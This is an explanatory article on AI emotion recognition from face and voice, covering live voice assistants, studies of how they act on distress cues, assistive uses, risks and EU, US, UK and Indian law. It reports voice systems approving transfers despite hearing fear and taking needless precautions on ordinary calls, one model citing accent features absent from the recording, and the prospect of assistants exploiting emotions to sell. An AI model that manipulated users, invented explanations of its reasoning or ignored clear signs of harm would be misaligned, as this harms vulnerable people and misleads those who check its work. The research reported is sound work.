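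Other participants could choose whether to see the prediction, and about a third did. Of those who were shown a prediction of "lie", 84% made the accusation. They were not generally more inclined to accuse others, so they seem to have done so because of the prediction. A police officer or insurer who buys a lie detector has also chosen to consult it, and may be just as ready to believe it.

Following the model made sense in the experiment because half of the statements were lies, so most of its "lie" verdicts were correct. At a border, where far fewer people lie, nearly all of its "lie" verdicts would be wrong. A guard who ignored them all would make far fewer mistakes than one who trusted them, but then the detector would be useless.

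## Should AI systems use facial and vocal signals during live conversation?

People adjust to each other's faces and voices throughout a conversation. They wait when someone draws breath to speak, explain again when someone frowns, and ask what is wrong when a friend sounds close to tears. AI assistants have begun to do some of this. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using features such as Voice and Dictation.

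### What do current assistants take in?

In older voice assistants, one model transcribed the speech, a second wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. The second model received only the transcript, so it couldn't respond to tone. Newer models process the sound directly. GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, and it decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. It launched without video, although users could still switch to older versions of ChatGPT Voice that had it.

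Google's Live API, a service for building live assistants on Gemini models, accepts sound and at most one video frame per second, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. At that rate, a facial expression lasting a fifth of a second would appear in a frame about one time in five.

The companies describe how their models handle emotion only in general terms. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) says GPT-Realtime-2, a model for developers, is better at speaking "empathetically when a user is frustrated", but gives no figure for how often it recognises frustration. Google offers an optional setting called affective dialog, which adapts replies to the user's expression and tone. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes the setting more cautiously, as an attempt to understand that expression and tone.

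The *GPT‑4o System Card* lists "ungrounded inference", or conclusions about a speaker that the sound can't support, among the risks of OpenAI's 2024 voice model. Before releasing GPT-Live, OpenAI had testers check whether it would identify speakers or their sensitive traits.

Other systems have a face or a body. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) introduces Emma, a video persona that uses gaze as one of its signals for taking turns. Early users told the company that talking to Emma was amazing and a little unsettling. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) describes a small robot, NAO, that chose among eight versions of each question based on the last emotion its software had recognised in the user.

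### Better timing

The simplest reason to use vocal signals is to know when to speak. Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that older assistants used a separate program to guess when the user had finished. The assistant cut the user off if the program guessed too early, and the conversation dragged if it guessed too late. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that Speak, a language-learning company, found almost 80% fewer interruptions with GPT-Live-1 than with turn-based systems. This is a customer's early result in a product announcement, but interruptions are easy to count, and language learners clearly benefit from more time to search for a word.

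Nuance Labs compared the timing of Emma's replies with the original speakers' timing on 1,785 questions from recorded conversations. Emma's timing overlapped with the speakers' by 89%, compared with 35% for the next closest system. However, the times for GPT-Live and Gemini Live included network delays, and human-like timing doesn't show that people understood each other better.

An assistant can take turns well without inferring anyone's feelings, and a mistake usually causes only an awkward pause. It can also clear up some misunderstandings without inferring feelings. If noise covers the name of a drug while a patient is confirming a new prescription, the assistant should ask the patient to repeat it, whatever the patient feels.

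### Noticing distress that words hide

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested how four live voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba respond when a speaker's voice conflicts with their words. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. In another, a bank customer approved a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice. In the last, a caller sarcastically agreed to volunteer at a food drive.

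Each of the four systems handled each call five times. They always ended the call with the crying caller and signed up the sarcastic volunteer, and they approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four could reliably tell. The fourth often called calm voices distressed too.

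The researchers then told the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress, coercion or insincerity. The systems escalated 15 of the 20 frightened transfers, but failed to approve 4 of the 20 calm ones. They kept the crying caller on the line only once in 20 runs. The voices were synthetic and there were only three scenarios, so these rates are rough.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 systems on 183 scenarios. In each scenario, the words stay the same but the sound changes, which changes the right action under the industry's rules or usual practice. For example, a customer agrees to a disconnection on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none applied the hold that the rules require.

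When the sound of a call warranted protective action, the 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. They took unnecessary precautions in 12% of ordinary calls. Even when the leading systems recognised a feeling, they disregarded it 52% of the time for quiet states such as resignation and confusion, compared with 6% for acute alarm such as panic. Human listeners might also miss quiet distress most easily, so help would be most valuable there.

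Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the leading systems' average score by only 0.04 out of 1, while perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28. On emotional calls, these systems did better than one that read only the words, but only when their instructions stated the relevant rule. A developer may therefore gain more by specifying what to do when a caller sobs than by improving the emotion detector. Most of these voices were synthetic too, and an AI judge approved most of the clips, although it had agreed with human listeners on only a third of the clips both judged. Mangla also reports that in *Hear2Act* (2026), another test of whether tone changes an assistant's actions, adding sound to a transcript barely changed the decisions of small open models.

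People's words already reveal much distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a ChatGPT update made with more than 170 mental health experts reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. A person's voice can add the most information when they can't or won't say what is wrong.

Tests in which people rate an assistant's empathy may not show whether it can detect an emotion that someone is hiding, and two studies from 2026 did not test this. In *Sympatheia* (2026), participants rated how well spoken replies to a neutral-sounding query fitted an emotion that the researchers had specified. In *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (2026), participants acted happy, sad or angry when speaking to an agent in virtual reality. Both designs can show whether people like a reply that fits an emotion.

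### Help for autistic and blind people

Some devices read other people's faces for the user. Superpower Glass consists of a phone app and Google Glass, a wearable computer with a camera. It detects the facial expressions of people the wearer looks at and gives the wearer social cues. Stanford researchers tested it in a randomised trial with 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12. Of these, 40 used the glasses alongside their usual behavioural therapy, and 31 had only the therapy. The researchers asked families to use the glasses for 20 minutes four times a week for six weeks.

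Children with the glasses gained 4.58 points more on a scale of everyday social skills, about as much as children typically gain from standard therapy. The result was significant even after the researchers corrected for measuring four outcomes. The other three outcomes also favoured the glasses, but were not significant after this correction.

The comparison group had no dummy device, so some of the benefit could come from the extra practice, up to eight hours, that children with the glasses had with their families. The glasses also encouraged children to look at faces, which may have helped even when the emotion labels were wrong. An earlier home study, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, found that 12 of 14 families noticed more eye contact, but it had no comparison group.

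A blind person could use similar glasses to learn that a friend is nodding or that a colleague has looked away. The glasses would only have to report movements, which software can measure better than feelings, and the wearer could interpret them. Sighted people use this information all the time, so a complete ban on such devices would keep it from those who need the most help getting it.

This comparison with ordinary perception is a good argument for allowing some uses. But a friend who misreads a face usually knows the person and can be corrected, while a company's assistant may repeat the same mistake with millions of people and store the results.

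### What could go wrong?

A live assistant can act on a wrong inference within seconds. If it mistakes a look of concentration for displeasure, it might apologise or change the subject whenever the user is thinking hard. This could happen often, since 7 of the 20 users in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* said they felt attentive before they began talking to the agent.

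Asking an AI system to explain its answer may not reveal a mistake. Bartelds and colleagues had speakers with different accents read passages about other countries. GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most 1 of 15 runs for each speaker. It attributed an Australian man's accent to Italy, the subject of his passage, and cited features that weren't in the recording.

Many actions based on facial and vocal signals do little harm if the inference is wrong. If an assistant wrongly infers that someone is confused and offers to explain again, the person can decline. In Mangla's tests, giving the AI audio of the call instead of a transcript reduced unsafe actions by 12 percentage points without increasing unnecessary precautions.

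Companies could also use how a person feels in the moment to sell them something. An assistant might offer a discount when someone sounds hesitant, or recommend a purchase when they sound lonely. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants chose books under five conditions, some of which included an AI that tried to persuade them. Participants were about equally confident in every condition that their book suited them. People may therefore not notice when an assistant steers them, and a satisfaction survey might not reveal it. But the AI did not adapt to anyone's face or voice, so the study can't show whether adapting to them would make persuasion more effective.

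The NAO robot experiment comes closer. It compared emotionally adapted conversation with a neutral script about studying, caffeine and sleep, then offered participants a drink to test whether the conversation affected their behaviour. But offering a drink once can't show what would happen after months of personalised selling. To test that, researchers could randomly give a sales assistant either customers' voices or only transcripts, then compare what customers buy and which purchases they later regret.

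The same signals could help customers if the company has told the assistant to help them rather than to close the sale. For example, the assistant could explain a contract again when someone sounds unsure. But customers usually can't tell which instruction the assistant has been given.

An assistant that responds warmly to a sad voice might also encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI tested GPT-Live for this and plans to monitor it, but monitoring alone can't show whether the voice made people dependent or dependent people used it more. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026) has a more useful design. Its main study randomly assigned 54 people to four groups. For the first of two weeks, one group used a companion that didn't adapt to multimodal signals. A longer study of this kind could measure whether that adaptation increases dependence.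 Some dependence may be worth accepting if a lonely person has nobody else to talk to.

Privacy is a problem even if nobody tries to manipulate the user. A company may already have recordings of its calls, but listening to thousands of them takes a long time. Once software has labelled them, the company needs only seconds to find every customer who sounded desperate. Microphones and cameras also pick up bystanders, who may not know that a system is analysing them. Detecting a bystander's voice can sometimes help protect the user, such as when someone is telling an elderly caller what to say to a bank. Even then, the assistant can respond to the warning sign without identifying the other speaker or storing a profile of them.

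An assistant may repeatedly misunderstand people with unusual expressions. Parkinson's disease, for example, can make a person's face and voice less expressive, so an assistant might keep asking whether they are unhappy. Users could tell the assistant to ignore their expression. However, some people would benefit from a system that pays closer attention to their speech. Someone who stammers is better off with an assistant that waits instead of treating every silence as the end of a sentence.

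Finally, people who know that software is analyzing their faces may start performing for it, such as by smiling through a boring meeting. There is little direct evidence of this with live assistants. People already manage their expressions around others, as DePaulo pointed out, so a system that only adjusts its own pace probably adds little pressure. The pressure would be much greater if the software sent a score to an employer.

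### Would a perfect system solve the problem?

Some of these objections would weaken if systems became more accurate, but the philosopher Alexandra Prégent (2026) argues in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* that accuracy would cause harms of its own. She imagines a system that reliably infers people's feelings in real time and allows for differences between individuals and cultures. Such a system wouldn't need each emotion to have one fixed expression, only enough regularity in the face, voice and body to learn from. Prégent therefore thinks her argument is compatible with Barrett's criticism of basic emotion theory.

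Prégent first argues that people use expressions to do things as well as to reveal feelings. Someone who is still irritated may apologise in a soft voice to show that they accept responsibility. A nurse may hide anxiety to reassure a patient, and a teacher may hide frustration so as not to discourage a student. These acts depend on others having no direct access to the person's feelings. Others have to interpret the expression, and they can ask about it and change their minds. Prégent calls this "epistemic friction".

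Suppose a device correctly detects a speaker's irritation during an apology and shows the listener the word "irritation". The listener may reject the apology because of it, even if the speaker sincerely intends to make amends. Prégent argues that sincerity depends more on what people stand by over time than on what they feel at that moment. People sometimes forgive someone while they are still angry, and committing to forgive can help the anger pass.

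Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) describes another of Prégent's scenarios, in which a system flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable and her employer stops her from operating. She is going through a divorce and is worried about one of her children, but insists she can do her job. To defend herself, she has to discuss her private life with her employer. The system may be right about her feelings, but her feelings don't show whether she can operate safely.

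Prégent argues that even if people got used to such systems and stopped caring about a little irritation in an apology, they would still lose the ability to take responsibility for a position before their feelings matched it. She accepts that exposing hidden feelings could sometimes prevent harm, for instance when someone fakes kindness to exploit another person. She thinks this might justify closer scrutiny in narrow, high-stakes settings that have independent standards of evidence, but not in everyday life.

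Prégent's claim that apology and reassurance could not survive this transparency seems too strong. People often accept a partner's apology even when they can tell the partner is still annoyed. This suggests that the main danger is treating a reading of someone's feelings as conclusive evidence of whether they are sincere, rather than simply knowing the feelings. Her proposed rules mostly address that danger. They would limit real-time emotion analysis in personal and professional relationships, give priority to what an apology or reassurance does, and keep emotional data out of performance reviews and disciplinary decisions.

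The argument is weaker against an assistant that merely waits when a user hesitates, because nobody receives a report on the user's feelings. Prégent also treats voluntary self-monitoring as a separate case, and accepts that the technology could help detect neurological disorders early or help some people recognise emotions.

### Which limits would help?

Developers could let a system use facial and vocal signals to adapt the conversation, but not to judge the person. For example, it could speak more slowly to someone who hesitates without recording that they are anxious or untrustworthy. The distinction is harder to apply when the adaptation has consequences, such as offering a better price to callers who sound doubtful. A useful test is whether anyone would lose something important if the inference were wrong.

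Asking a person is often better than inferring from their face or voice. "Would you like me to go through that again?" gives the person control, and their answer is better evidence than a frown. But repeated questions are annoying, and a caller may not be able to answer honestly if a fraudster is listening in.

Processing recordings on the user's device keeps them off a central server. *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Luján-Mora, 2025) describes an emotion detector that processes students' data on their own phones, tablets and laptops. This would protect the recordings, but if a teacher receives the result, the student still loses control over what the teacher knows. On-device processing also does little for phone calls, because the company has to receive the caller's voice to answer.

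Consent means the most when people choose a tool for their own benefit and can easily turn it off. It means less when an employee fears losing a job or a customer has no other way to reach a company. One person also can't consent for everyone else in the room.

Deleting the inferences right after the conversation would prevent a company from using them later for marketing or credit decisions. But without any record, it would be hard to check whether the system treats some groups worse than others. The company could run that check on recordings from volunteers instead.

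### A strained voice on a support call

Suppose a customer calls an energy company about an overdue bill and says in a strained voice, "It's fine, just take the full payment." They may be unable to afford the bill, but they may also be angry about the wait or have a cold.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 such calls come from people in serious financial difficulty, and the system detects strain in 70% of those 50 callers and 20% of the other 950. It would flag 35 people in difficulty and 190 others. If the company marked all 225 as financially vulnerable, it would be right about only 16% of them.

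The assistant could instead say that it can take the full amount, spread the payments or connect the caller to a person, and ask which they prefer. If this takes ten seconds, the company could make the offer only to callers who sound strained, or to everyone:

| Who gets the offer | Callers in difficulty reached | Other callers who hear it | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers who sound strained | 35 of 50 | 190 of 950 | About 38 minutes |
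| Everyone | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | About 2 hours 47 minutes |

Making the offer to everyone is probably better. It reaches the 15 people the detector would miss, doesn't favour callers who can sound upset, and requires no emotion recognition. Vocal signals become more useful when the help takes more staff time. Giving all 1,000 callers twenty minutes with a debt adviser would take 333 hours, while giving it only to the 225 who sounded strained would take 75. Even then, the assistant should ask whether a caller wants the appointment, and callers who sound calm should be able to request one.

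If the assistant hears someone telling the caller what to say, asking aloud whether the caller is under pressure could make things worse. The assistant could instead delay the payment and arrange for someone to call back later, without accusing anyone.

When the assistant transfers the call to a human worker, it should pass on what the caller asked for rather than an emotion score. The worker can judge the caller's mood by listening, unless other software has changed the voice. *Technologies IAffectives* (Guerouaou, 2026) discusses SoftBank's "Emotion Canceling" voice engine, which makes angry customers sound calmer to call-centre staff. This could spare workers some abuse, but it might also hide strain that would have led them to offer help. The company might also want to analyse the workers' own voices, which EU law largely prohibits (Biometric Update, *EPIC*).

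## What does the law allow?

The European Union bans employers from using AI to infer a job applicant's emotions from tone of voice, but it does not ban border guards outright from using AI to judge whether a traveller is lying. The United States has no general federal law on either practice, though federal and state laws cover parts of the subject, mainly lie detectors at work and the collection of biometric data.

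### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), biometric data include facial expressions, voice, gait and typing rhythm. Unlike in EU data protection law, the data don't have to be capable of identifying anyone. The definition doesn't cover software that judges mood only from written words.

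Inferring from a smile that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but just detecting the smile doesn't. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, so a camera that warns a drowsy driver isn't covered by the definition either.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Act bases the ban on the power that employers and schools have over people, and on doubts about whether the technology works.

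The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give examples of where the ban begins:

| Setting | Not covered by the ban | Banned |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Inferring that a customer is angry | Inferring that an employee is angry |
| Office computer | Inferring emotion from the words an employee writes | Inferring emotion from how the employee types |
| Television studio | Counting how often presenters smile | Inferring that presenters are unhappy |
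| Online exam | Tracking where a student looks | Inferring that the student is anxious |
| Language app with emotion recognition | A learner uses it privately | A school requires students to use it |

A call centre may analyse its employees' emotions for their own training only if the results never reach the human resources department or affect their jobs. The guidelines also apply the ban to job applicants, although the article mentions only the workplace. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban covers.

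The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer could measure the anxiety of someone handling dangerous chemicals, but could not monitor office staff for stress. Software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions is allowed.

According to the same guidelines, software that looks for depression or burnout in staff is banned. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. The ban might or might not cover an employer's use of a voice test for depression, like the one Kintsugi developed.

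### High-risk systems and the duty to inform

Outside work and education, the Act usually classes emotion recognition as "high-risk" rather than banning it. Developers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce the risks, show that the system performs as intended, and make human oversight possible. Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition in general, and separately lists polygraphs and "similar tools" used by police or by migration, asylum and border authorities. A high-risk listing doesn't make a use legal if another law forbids it.

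The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count voice stress analysis, eye tracking and software that interprets microexpressions as tools similar to polygraphs. A program that transcribes a police interview and marks changes in pitch or speed is not a lie detector if it does not assess honesty, though it might still be an emotion recognition system. Under the draft, a smartwatch that shows wearers their mood is also high-risk, as is a call centre's analysis of customers' voices. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

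The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus left the existing bans in force.

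| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for new high-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Private companies can keep using a high-risk system that doesn't meet the requirements if it was on the market before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly after that date.

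Article 50(3) requires an organisation that uses emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, whether the software analyses them live or from a recording. The organisation must say that the system is operating but need not explain why, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The article exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. An illegal use remains illegal even if people are told about it, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out.

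### The United States

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from asking employees or applicants to take a lie-detector test. The Act defines lie detectors to include voice stress analysers and similar devices used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. The few exempt private employers, such as some security firms, may use only a polygraph.

Software that scores honesty from a video interview fits this definition fairly well, although Congress wrote it long before such software existed. An employer might argue that a program isn't a "device", or that its score isn't the kind of diagnostic opinion the Act describes. The argument for applying the Act is much weaker if the software scores enthusiasm or teamwork. The Act exempts government employers and doesn't cover police questioning of suspects, so police forces can still use the Computer Voice Stress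 Analyzer.

Massachusetts has a broader law, which covers any device or written examination meant to help detect deception or verify truthfulness. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, a job applicant at the pharmacy chain CVS argued that his HireVue video interview was an illegal lie-detector test. He said the interview included questions about integrity and that software had analysed his face and voice. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2024. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the interview was a lie-detector test. Still, an employer can face such a claim even if it doesn't call its software a lie detector.

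Since 2020, Illinois has required employers that use AI to analyse applicants' video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their consent. Employers must also delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. The biometric law may not cover every system that analyses tone, because a program that measures only pitch and pauses might not create a voiceprint.

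Several newer state rules mention emotion or expression directly or affect software that analyses them:

- An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states.
- California employment regulations, in force since October 2025, warn that software analysing applicants' facial expressions or tone of voice may discriminate by race, sex or disability.
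- Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell people when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions, and may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect.

The California and Illinois employment rules leave an employer free to use an inaccurate system if it fails equally for every protected group.

### Britain and India

Britain has no specific ban on emotion recognition, but data protection law requires an organisation that processes people's faces or voices to have a lawful reason and to treat those people fairly. In October 2022 the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations not to rely on "emotion analysis" technologies. It said it had not yet seen one that complied with data protection law, and that the technology might never work. In its June 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the ICO again named the inference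 of emotions and intentions as a concern.

India's strongest protection is against forced testing, whether or not the test is accurate. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that investigators may not force anyone to take a polygraph test, a brain-scanning test or a "truth serum", because doing so violates the right not to incriminate oneself. The results of a voluntary test are not admissible by themselves, but evidence found with their help can be. The ruling doesn't settle whether police could run software on an ordinary video of an interview, since the suspect would not have to take a separate test.

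### A border lie detector

The European Commission's draft guidelines describe a system that gives a border guard a "credibility indicator" during an interview, and classify it as high-risk rather than banned. It is very similar to iBorderCtrl, which interviews travellers and analyses their faces for signs of deception. The system described in the guidelines is high-risk even if the guard makes the final decision, because the guard may rely too heavily on the software.

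Which rules apply depends on what the system infers. A system that detects fear as a sign of lying is probably also an emotion recognition system and would need an assessment by an outside body. A system meant to predict from gaze or speech that a traveller will commit a crime may break a different ban in the AI Act, on predicting crimes from a person's profile or personality alone.

A new system would have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, while one in use before then could have until August 2030. Until those dates, travellers must rely mostly on data protection law, fundamental rights and the rules on border checks. The US polygraph act would not help a traveller at an American border, because it protects only employees and job applicants.

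### An interview platform that scores tone

The EU ban almost certainly covers an interview platform that tells employers an applicant sounds enthusiastic or anxious. A platform that reports only speaking speed and the length of pauses doesn't infer an emotion. But if it turns those measurements into a score for "positive attitude", the Commission would still treat this as emotion recognition.

An honesty score is harder to classify. The EU's listings for lie detectors cover only police and migration authorities, and the Commission says in its draft that lie detectors have a different purpose from emotion recognition. A vendor could therefore argue that the workplace ban doesn't cover its honesty score. The likely reply is that the score infers an intention to deceive from biometric data, and the 2025 guidelines extend the ban to intentions. Even if the vendor won that argument, the platform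 would still be high-risk because it is recruitment software.

In the United States, the honesty score would be legally riskier for the vendor's customers than the enthusiasm score, because of the federal polygraph act and the Massachusetts law. The enthusiasm score would be legal in most states. In Illinois, the employer would need consent to analyse a video interview, but the state's video interview law does not mention audio-only interviews.

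### A consumer assistant that reacts to a voice

The EU ban doesn't stop a voice assistant at home from responding gently to someone who sounds sad. The company running it would have to tell users that it uses emotion recognition, and the high-risk requirements would apply to new systems from December 2027. The Commission's draft says AI companions could fall into this category if they are meant to infer emotions from voice or video calls. An assistant that only waits for a user to finish speaking would not fall into it.

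The classification depends on the purpose the developer gives the system. This test suits older software that labels each recording "happy" or "angry". It is harder to apply to a model that processes sound directly, which may change its reply in response to a trembling voice without producing a label. A company that advertises that its assistant adapts to users' emotions will struggle to deny that this is a purpose. If it advertises only natural conversation, the answer is less clear, even when the model behaves the same way.

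As with the language app, a school could not require students to use an assistant that infers their emotions. Separate bans on manipulation and exploitation could apply in any setting if a company used the assistant to exploit a lonely or elderly person in a way likely to cause significant harm.

### Are the rules too weak or too strict?

Critics who want a wider ban object most to its omission of policing and border control. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities recommended banning almost all emotion recognition, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to include policing and border control, but the final law left them out. If the ban protects employees because they can't easily refuse, that reason applies at least as strongly to asylum seekers and suspects in custody. The Commission's guidelines also say that the ban doesn't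 stop a supermarket from using cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, provided that the supermarket has safeguards and doesn't track its staff.

Defenders of the exceptions can reply that detecting lies is a legitimate part of police and border work, and that the high-risk rules will force vendors to produce evidence. But the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy and sets no minimum. A vendor might comply by correctly reporting 75% accuracy, even though almost everyone its system flagged at a border would be telling the truth.

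The opposite criticism is that the rules ban useful or harmless tools. The Commission considers it illegal for an employer to analyse the emotional tone of video meetings, even to help colleagues notice a conflict early. It also rejects software that looks for burnout, though some employees might welcome such software. But employees could find it hard to refuse these tools, and an employer could learn much the same from an anonymous survey.

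The complaint is stronger for products that people choose for themselves. According to Heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the draft's treatment of smartwatches is likely to cause debate in the wearables industry. A watch that shows a mood estimate only to its wearer would be in the same legal category as software that analyses suspects' emotions for the police, although the wearer can ignore the estimate or take off the watch.
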